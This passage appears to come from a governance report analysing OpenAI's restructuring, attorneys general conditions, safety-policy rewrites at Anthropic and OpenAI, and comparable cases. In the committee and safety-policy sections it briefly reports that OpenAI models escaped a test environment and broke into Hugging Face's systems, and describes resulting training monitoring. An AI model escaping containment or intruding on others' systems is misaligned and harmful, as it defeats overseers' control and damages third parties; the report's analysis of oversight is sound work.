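By insisting that the nonprofit keep control, the two attorneys general also preserved their own oversight of OpenAI's business. Attorneys general supervise charities, but only stockholders can sue a PBC over how its directors balance mission and profit, so the two would have lost nearly all their influence over the business if the nonprofit had given up control.

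A statement of no objection is weaker than approval because the official agrees not to oppose a transaction but doesn't rule that it is lawful or the best way to pursue the charity's mission. California's commitment also depends on the information that OpenAI supplied, including that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. If OpenAI left out material facts, the commitment no longer holds. In the memorandum, the California Attorney General "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", and the agreement doesn't affect anyone else's rights in other lawsuits.

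### Who can change each condition

The two states' conditions are nearly identical. This table covers the ones that matter most for control of the mission.

| Condition | Who can change or waive it | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the PBC | The nonprofit's board, by giving up its OpenAI Class N stock | As long as the nonprofit holds that stock | The attorneys general |
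| The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit, together with the PBC's board and stockholders | As long as the nonprofit holds that stock | The nonprofit and the attorneys general |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security issues | The nonprofit, together with the PBC's board and stockholders | No end date, but the nonprofit's veto over changes depends on its OpenAI Class N stock | The attorneys general, and probably the nonprofit as a stockholder |
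| A nonprofit committee can halt a model's release | The attorneys general can waive it; the nonprofit's board sets the committee's other powers | No end date | The nonprofit, under a contract with the PBC, and the attorneys general |
| Most PBC directors are independent | The attorneys general can waive it, but the PBC's board decides who is independent | No end date | The attorneys general |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of major changes | The attorneys general | No end date | The attorneys general |

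The California memorandum as a whole ends only if the nonprofit and the attorney general agree in writing. It doesn't require them to notify the public or hold a hearing first, so a later attorney general could release OpenAI from every California condition with the consent of the nonprofit's board. While the memorandum is in force, either party can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Jennings could presumably waive Delaware's conditions herself, because she set them in return for not objecting.

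The nonprofit signed the California memorandum, but the PBC is not a party to it. California can enforce many of the conditions only by making the nonprofit use its power over the PBC. If the nonprofit gave up that power, commitments with no end date, such as having a majority of independent directors, would become much harder to enforce.

### Control "so long as" the nonprofit keeps its stock

The nonprofit keeps control of the PBC "so long as" it holds OpenAI Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves any decision to give up that stock to the nonprofit's board. This protects the nonprofit's control from investors and managers but not from its own directors.

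Those directors have a legal duty to the mission, so their reason for giving up control would have to be consistent with the mission. They might argue, for example, that OpenAI could raise money for safety research only if investors controlled the company. An attorney general who disagreed could sue them. Giving up the stock would probably also count as a change of control, which would entitle the state to be notified.

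### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive. Fried and Reiter explain that holders of two thirds of the votes outside the nonprofit can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Obsolete incorrectly described the nonprofit as having sole authority over both appointment and removal.

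This is a limited override clause. On a board of nine, the other stockholders could dismiss three directors in a year without the nonprofit's consent, but the nonprofit would choose their replacements. The threat of dismissal may still influence directors considering an expensive safety measure.

In October 2025 the nonprofit owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%. If every ordinary share outside the nonprofit has one vote, removing a director takes two thirds of the remaining 74%, or slightly more than 49% of the company. The other investors and employees hold less than that, so Microsoft can block any removal by itself. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) instead interprets the clause as counting the nonprofit's ordinary shares, in which case removal would need about 90% of the votes outside the nonprofit.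 The ownership percentages may have changed as OpenAI raised more money.

### Putting the mission first on safety questions

On most matters, the PBC's directors have the usual duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, including the company's mission. On "safety and security issues", its certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Directors are protected from liability for following this rule, so an investor who lost money because the board held back a dangerous model would have little chance of winning damages from them.

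This commitment is stronger than anything in Delaware's default rules for PBCs, but its scope depends on what counts as a safety issue. The certificate does not define "safety and security", as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The attorneys general specified only that the term includes everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

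Deciding whether something is a safety issue can therefore matter as much as the rule itself. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to give an AI agent access to customers' bank accounts. The directors can weigh the expected revenue if they treat this as a question of product design, but not if they treat it as a security question.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the PBC. It can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot serve on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

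The committee's powers come from two documents that OpenAI has not published: a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024, and a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does about safety and security. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General the contract and any material amendments, and must announce material changes to the committee's authority in advance. The state would therefore know about such a change beforehand, but would have to go to court to stop it.

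Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. In the same testimony, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee's requests for more information had caused other delays. So the committee has used its power, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had known about earlier failures of the test environments, or that it had any staff of its own. The power to halt releases would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally. The committee would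 have had to use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models, and to do that, its part-time members need people to tell them what is going wrong.

### Independent directors and overlapping boards

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have a relationship that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. The board therefore decides whether its own members meet the standard.

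According to Obsolete, four of the PBC's first eight directors might not qualify. One was Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the other three ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The overlap between the boards weakens the nonprofit's control more than any gap in the wording. When the restructuring took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. If the PBC's board wanted to change the mission, most of the people deciding whether the nonprofit should allow it would already have voted for it. As nonprofit directors, they must act for the mission, and OpenAI must train them every year on the difference between their two roles, but they would still be reviewing their own decision.

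The attorneys general required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one by early September 2026, but *OpenAI Report Card*'s October count suggests that it had two such directors by then. Two directors can't outvote the other nine, but they can object, ask for separate legal advice and alert state authorities.

### What the state hears about

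The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction of OpenAI Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice counts only if it includes all material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposal.

The notice clause does not give the attorney general a veto. If he objects, he has to persuade either the nonprofit to change its decision or a court to intervene. Twenty-one days is a short time to prepare a case about a company of this size.

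Surprisingly, the list covers the PBC's mission but not the nonprofit's own. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's existing purpose "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the wording on the day of the restructuring without clearly preventing a later amendment. The nonprofit's directors, who can amend its certificate alone, might therefore change its purpose without giving notice under this clause. Charity law would still apply, and the PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, so making the same change to the PBC's mission would eventually trigger notice.

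The memorandum also gives the OpenAI Charter some new protection by requiring the PBC to publish it. The Charter describes the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. If OpenAI's managers took the Charter's promise to assist a rival off the company's website, California could argue that they had broken the agreement. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the PBC's certificate to bind the company legally, and the certificate does not include it.

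### How OpenAI Class N rights can change or end

One share of OpenAI Class N stock gives the nonprofit a majority of the votes in elections of PBC directors, according to Fried and Reiter. The share is separate from the nonprofit's 26% stake, so new investors can dilute that stake without weakening the nonprofit's control of the board.

While the nonprofit holds this stock, the PBC needs its written approval to:

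- amend the article of the certificate that contains the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more OpenAI Class N stock
- create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors
- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of OpenAI Class N stock

Changing the mission requires the nonprofit's approval, but that approval is probably not sufficient. Under Delaware's default rules, the PBC's board must also adopt a resolution to amend the certificate, and a majority of the voting stock must approve it. If ordinary shares have one vote each and OpenAI Class N stock adds none on amendments, the nonprofit and Microsoft together held about 53% of the vote in October 2025, enough to approve a change to the mission without any other investor. Without Microsoft, the nonprofit would have needed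 the support of roughly half of the shares held by other investors.

Other stockholders can therefore help the nonprofit change the mission or refuse to help, but they can't change it against the nonprofit's wishes. They also have no vote if the nonprofit gives up its OpenAI Class N stock.

The clause on the rights of OpenAI's Class N stock covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which avoids a gap in the fictional Larkfield's certificate. The clause on the mission, however, as the memorandum quotes it, refers only to amending the article. Because OpenAI Group was formed in 2025, Delaware law would not automatically extend a restriction on mergers to a conversion into another kind of company. A conversion that kept the nonprofit's Class N stock but replaced the mission might therefore fall outside the clause, unless other wording in the certificate or the related contracts covers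 it. The nonprofit's main protection would be its power over OpenAI Group's board, which would have to approve a conversion first.

### Changes since October 2025

By early September 2026 the PBC had not amended its certificate, and Not For Private Gain knew of no event that would have required notice to the states. A stock market listing is the most likely reason for an amendment. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing but had not decided on the timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

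A stock market listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. But if the listing involved new stock that could vote on directors, or an amendment that weakened the rights of OpenAI's Class N stock, the nonprofit's board would have to approve, and investors might press it to do so. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the Safety and Security Committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

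Aguilar and Bracy point out that the nonprofit could also sell its 26% stake and keep control. OpenAI's Class N stock would then work much like Anthropic's Class T stock, since its holder would elect directors but have no financial interest in the company. But the buyers of the nonprofit's ordinary shares could use them in votes to remove directors.

Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause OpenAI's public offering or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks of its governance. Ten state attorneys general also wrote to the SEC, but they were worried that Altman's personal investments could harm state pension funds that would have to buy OpenAI's stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe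 of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). The SEC protects investors, so it can require OpenAI to explain its mission to them, but it has no role in deciding whether OpenAI keeps it.

A listing would also make it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the minimum stake needed to sue would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million.

### Control before and after

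The restructuring looks like a victory for the nonprofit when compared with the December 2024 plan, but a defeat when compared with the structure that existed before. This table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the business | The nonprofit | The PBC's board, with the nonprofit as a minority stockholder | The PBC's board, appointed by the nonprofit |
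| When mission and profit conflict | The mission comes first | Directors balance them | The mission comes first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Over the nonprofit's control of the whole business | Almost none over the business | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 commitments |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or about 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more stock if OpenAI's value grows enough |
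| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

The last row describes a commitment that OpenAI gave up almost unnoticed. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence. If OpenAI announces that it has built AGI, an independent panel must also verify the claim.

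The nonprofit can still stop the release of an AGI system on safety grounds. But it could influence who owns a safe system or receives its profits only through its power to appoint directors and its rights as a stockholder.

### The critics and the defence

Obsolete argued that OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission better than the old structure did. After a year of interviews with legal experts, Obsolete concluded that the outcome depended more on politics than on law. Both attorneys general are elected, OpenAI had become central to the economy, and its executives had reportedly suggested that it might leave California. Altman said publicly that he had promised Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if Bonta sued.

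Bonta had good reason to settle for conditions, because he could stop the restructuring only by suing one of his state's most important companies. But this doesn't show that he gave in to pressure. He and Jennings obtained commitments that OpenAI had not originally offered, and the company gave up a central part of its first plan.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the restructuring "impermissible" because, in his view, it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit company. His objection is strongest where the boards overlap, because the people who exercise the nonprofit's formal authority over the PBC also sit on the PBC's board. In January 2024, Public Citizen (2024) had already urged Bonta to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit.

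Other critics think the nonprofit sold its rights too cheaply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates the loss at more than $250 billion, mainly because the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit had received fair value. Delaware hired Moelis to analyse the deal, and OpenAI has said that the nonprofit's board had independent advice. But the details of the old profit caps were never public, so outsiders can't check whether the 26% stake was a fair price.

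The restructuring also creates a new incentive, because the nonprofit receives additional stock if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Safety and Security Committee to favour speed when it decides whether to release a model. The old arrangement had a similar problem, since the nonprofit gained most if profits exceeded the caps.

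In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan and wrote that the petition against it "advances serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus. OpenAI stressed that the nonprofit would stay in control and that investors had been unwilling to fund the old structure. The restructuring also turned the nonprofit's uncertain claim on future profits into stock it could use much sooner. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, was unconvinced by the funding argument because he thought a cap of 100 times the original investment barely limited OpenAI's ability to raise funds.

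Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, considered the final terms better than the earlier proposals. She and two colleagues had previously warned that OpenAI would face legal complications if it tried to escape the nonprofit's control. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

These judgments are compatible. The attorneys general prevented OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control and secured a stronger safety rule than PBC law requires, but they also accepted a structure in which the mission no longer has priority over everything else. The nonprofit kept the power that matters most to people mainly concerned about a dangerous release, while the loss is much greater for those who relied on OpenAI's promise to share the profits of AGI with the world.

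Fried and Reiter criticise the arrangement from the opposite direction. They think directors who answer to nobody may do too much, as well as too little, and that OpenAI's investors have no way to replace them comparable to the one in Anthropic's trust agreement. Stockholders can remove a third of the PBC's board, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the nonprofit's directors choose the replacements and stockholders can't remove those directors.

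### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. His claim was worth $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Before the trial, the judge made clear that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the case.

In May 2026, in the latest reported ruling, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. O'Brien described the ruling as removing an obstacle to OpenAI's listing. It did not vindicate the restructuring, because it didn't settle whether Musk's claim was right.

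The case shows how few people can challenge a change in OpenAI's mission. Musk gave the nonprofit money when it started, could afford years of litigation and could argue that his donations came with enforceable conditions. He still lost because he sued too late. Most people have never given OpenAI anything, so they can't make his argument. They can ask an attorney general to act, as the 2025 petitioners did, but they can't force one to.

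The attorneys general still have their own powers. Aguilar and Bracy report that California, responding to a public records request, confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it was investigating OpenAI. The failure of Musk's lawsuit leaves the two states as the main outside enforcers of the nonprofit's mission. If they decide not to act, or wait until a court considers their claims too late, OpenAI could in practice be free of a commitment that no one released it from.

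## How missions change without an amendment

A lab can stop doing what its mission seems to require without changing its certificate of incorporation. Its managers can rewrite the safety policy that turns the mission into rules. Staff and investors can pressure a board into reversing a decision. Owners can leave a guardian's powers intact but move the decision outside them. Outsiders often find such changes harder to trace than an amendment because there may be no vote or Delaware filing.

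### How the safety policies changed

Both labs put their rules about when a model is too dangerous to train or release in published policies, not in their missions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Both policies list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it has them. This table shows the main commitments the companies replaced in 2025 and 2026.

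| Date | Earlier commitment | Replacement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases no model above "medium" risk | OpenAI can release models with dangerous capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The "low" and "medium" levels had played no part in its day-to-day work |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework covers AI persuasion | OpenAI handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse | New criteria for the risks that the framework covers |
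| May 2025 | Anthropic's stricter security standard covers all insiders except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | The standard leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main threat |
| February 2026 | Anthropic trains and deploys no model without adequate safeguards | Public goals, regular risk reports, and a duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals | A pause by one developer could leave the world less safe |
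| July 2026 | Anthropic shows unredacted risk reports to all regular staff | Anthropic shows them to at least 200 employees | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

The most important change came in February 2026. In 2024 Anthropic described its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, but acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

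Anthropic has replaced the old limit with published safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report that explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these reports let Anthropic decide to proceed while still signalling that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high. The public therefore learns more about the risks than before, but has lost a rule that would have stopped Anthropic from taking them.

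The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the RSP. The board approves them in consultation with the Trust, and stockholders have no vote. The trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board by February 2026, so the Trust was in a position to resist the rewrite. How the directors voted is not public.

OpenAI's procedure depends more on one person. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and recommends whether to adopt them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, appoints the group's members and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but changes don't need its approval.

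Fortune (2025) reported the earlier "medium" limit and found that experts disagreed about OpenAI's 2025 changes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as stricter, with "stronger requirements" for what counts as minimising a risk. The new requirements may well be better thought out, but outsiders could more easily check a ban on everything above a published risk level than a judgment that safeguards are sufficient.

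Policies can also change to fit what a company has already done. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it once finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the RSP extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush the tests. The delay was trivial and the reason for the change was sensible, but the case shows that a company can loosen its own rule after failing to meet it.

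### Astra and the rule to halt development

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in August 2026. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model has "Critical" cyber capabilities, until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level. These capabilities include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

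On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Much of the work on Astra stopped until it could meet new security requirements, which some of the training and testing already met.

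OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating but still referred readers to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but apparently did not do so in time. It can argue that its new security requirements were the safeguards it had to specify. But the published framework set no standard for the Critical level, so OpenAI was left to decide both what would satisfy the rule and whether its own work did.

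The same freedom let OpenAI become stricter quickly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the training being monitored. This change did not require a board or stockholder vote either.

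### Clauses that depend on rivals

Both companies have clauses that tie their safeguards to what other developers do. OpenAI's concerns "marginal risk", the danger its model would add when a rival's model already exists. If another developer produces a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm what the rival did and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

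The clause has conditions that make it considerably narrower than Fortune's summary, which omitted them and described it as permission to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But the rival whose safeguards set the minimum may be very careless, and OpenAI itself judges whether its model adds much to the danger.

Anthropic's old commitment wasn't entirely unconditional either. A footnote in the 2024 version of the RSP let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Since February 2026 rivals have had a much larger role. Anthropic now has a duty to delay in only two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

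- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

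Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are each two months behind, one careless and one very careful. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. OpenAI promised in its Charter that in this kind of close race it would stop competing and help a rival that was about to win. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases these duties don't cover, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

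The RSP gives the Trust an unusual power in such a race. If rivals' behaviour plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The trustees could therefore stop Anthropic from relying on the argument that someone else would build the model anyway. But the board only has to consult the trustees on changes to the RSP, so it could remove the approval requirement over their objections. The trustees' best protection would again be their power over the directors.

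### The case for revisable policies

Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework" that it has "always intended" to be a living document. OpenAI also calls its framework a living document and plans to review it at least once a year. Both companies can fairly argue that anyone who relied on these policies knew they would change.

A company that could never revise its tests might end up running useless ones. In 2023 nobody had much experience of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks, and some early rules became outdated. For example, the first RSP set a fixed share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities during tests, and Anthropic dropped the figure because such methods can go out of date as research advances. Some revisions have also added protections. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

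This argument works better for tests and thresholds than for the commitment that Anthropic gave up in February 2026. When Anthropic made the RSP more flexible in 2024, it stressed that it was "maintaining" its commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards, which suggested that the details could change but the commitment would not. It later gave up the commitment mainly because of its view of competitors, not because it had learned something new about how to measure danger.

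Public statements can also go further than the policy behind them. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its work for as long as it takes to be confident that its systems are safe. He attached no condition about rivals in that sentence, but the July 2026 RSP includes such conditions, so someone who heard only the speech would think Anthropic had committed to more than its policy says.

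California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Both labs keep a separate document for this purpose. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices beyond what the law requires. The state can therefore seek to penalize a company for breaking its legal framework, but the act doesn't stop the company from rewriting a voluntary one.

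### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed the board to reinstate him. Altman returned after four days. Three of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new directors.

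This required no amendment to the nonprofit's certificate. The directors used their legal power to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make 770 people work under a new one. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept full control of a company with almost no employees. The employees and Microsoft had no vote on the board, but together they could make its decision too damaging to keep.

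It is less clear that Altman's dismissal was a fight over the mission. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that it was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review concluded the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a worry about AI safety, but adds that the precise dynamics remain contested. Former directors testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that Altman had misled them. These accounts may overlap, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them also can't be sure that he is following the mission.

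Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic with Idan Reiter, thinks the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". They had doubted that Altman could lead a safe OpenAI, but afterwards he was still in charge, and the directors and several of the researchers most concerned about safety were gone. Fried also suggests that this made OpenAI less safe, which is harder to support because nobody knows what would have happened if the directors had kept quiet or the staff had accepted their decision.

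Whatever the reason for the dismissal, later directors have seen what happened to their predecessors. Fried argues that the current board is no more formally constrained than the 2023 board was. He also expects pressure from the stock market. If investors offered a low price for OpenAI's shares because of its structure, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 conditions.

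### Unused overrides and empty seats

Stockholders may be able to influence trustees without using an override clause. Fried calls the override clause in Anthropic's trust agreement a kill switch and considers it the feature that makes the arrangement workable. He told Gioino that he expects guardians to give way when investors strongly object to their plans. Zach Stein-Perlman based his early criticism of the Trust on the same prediction, though he saw giving way as a weakness.

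The prediction is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. Fried himself says that Anthropic's structure hasn't been tested. If the trustees have never objected to a risky decision, outsiders can't tell whether they feared the override or agreed with the decision. A resigning trustee's account would be better evidence, as would a record of a plan that the trustees dropped after stockholders complained, but no such evidence is public.

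The listing has also changed whom the trustees might fear. If the founders' Class F share counts towards the override, outside investors can no longer use the override without the founders. If the trustees held back, they would then be responding more to the founders' wishes than to those of outside investors.

An empty board seat can shift control as effectively as an amendment that abolishes the seat. At Anthropic, for example, a vacancy in one of the Trust's four seats left the board with three Trust directors and three others. This doesn't establish that any decision would have gone differently with a seventh director, or that anyone kept the seat empty on purpose, since finding someone with the right expertise and no conflict of interest can take months.

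The attorneys general gave OpenAI's nonprofit a year to find a second director from outside the company's board. The nonprofit took most of that year, appointing Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose so little.

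### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters within their remit. For about two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the brand would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents organised boycotts, and several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments from Unilever. Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. The first drop is easier to connect with the dispute, since many other things affect a large company's share price over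 six months.

Unilever ended the dispute in 2022 by giving the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal and the parties settled. The deal took the disputed part of the business out of the board's control, so Unilever didn't have to abolish the board or amend its powers. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive, which Ben & Jerry's claimed was punishment for supporting its activism, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield left as the conflict continued. Unilever eventually separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

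Fried and Reiter named their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, after this case. They define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the danger that mission guardians will harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians want. They count only three for-profit businesses that have ever had guardians who can override investors. In their view, the arrangement failed spectacularly at Ben & Jerry's, broke down at OpenAI in November 2023, and is untested at Anthropic. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start AI companies, did not give their companies such guardians.

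Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the first can support a different conclusion. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to somebody else. A guardian with a veto over such transfers might have succeeded. Fried wants investors to be able to remove guardians who go too far, but someone who agreed with the Ben & Jerry's board could argue that its powers were too narrow.

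An AI lab could make a similar transfer by licensing its models to a partner. The guardians might still control what the lab itself released, but the partner would make its own decisions about the technology unless the licence gave the guardians a say. OpenAI's nonprofit has some protection against this, since the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets. The wording of the certificate determines whether a broad licence would count as such a sale.

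Fried also thinks the two labs acquired their guardians differently. Anthropic could have picked any structure and chose this one, whereas OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had to fit each new arrangement around that choice when it needed money. This may help explain why OpenAI's investors have pushed so hard against its structure, but we can't tell from it how Anthropic's investors would behave in a serious conflict.

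### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had no guardian to protect its mission from changes by its owners. Musk set it up in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported that, according to Nevada records, xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

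xAI had to take a formal step to do this, unlike the managers and investors in the other cases. But it made no announcement, and more than a year passed before the change became widely known. Anyone could have found it in the state's records, provided they had thought to look. The change removed a legal duty to consider the public benefit, though it isn't evidence by itself that xAI began to develop AI differently.

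### Who acts, who finds out and who can sue

| Route | Who acts | Notice to the public | Legal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewrites its RSP | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in consultation with the Trust | The new text and a log of changes, no later than the day they take effect | Usually none for the change itself; California can sue over breaches of the separate framework that its law requires |
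| OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or someone he designates, unless the board reverses the decision | The framework sets no notice period | As for Anthropic; the attorneys general can also act if the change breaches the 2025 conditions |
| Staff and investors put pressure on a board | Employees who threaten to leave and investors who threaten to withhold money | None, unless the dispute becomes public | Probably none, because people can normally resign or decline to invest |
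| Trustees hold back for fear of an override | The trustees, in response to stockholders | None | Probably none, unless holding back breaches the trust agreement |
| A guardian's board seat stays empty | Whoever has to fill it or consent to the choice | The list of directors reveals the vacancy but not the reason | At Anthropic, possibly a suit by the company or long-term stockholders under the trust agreement |
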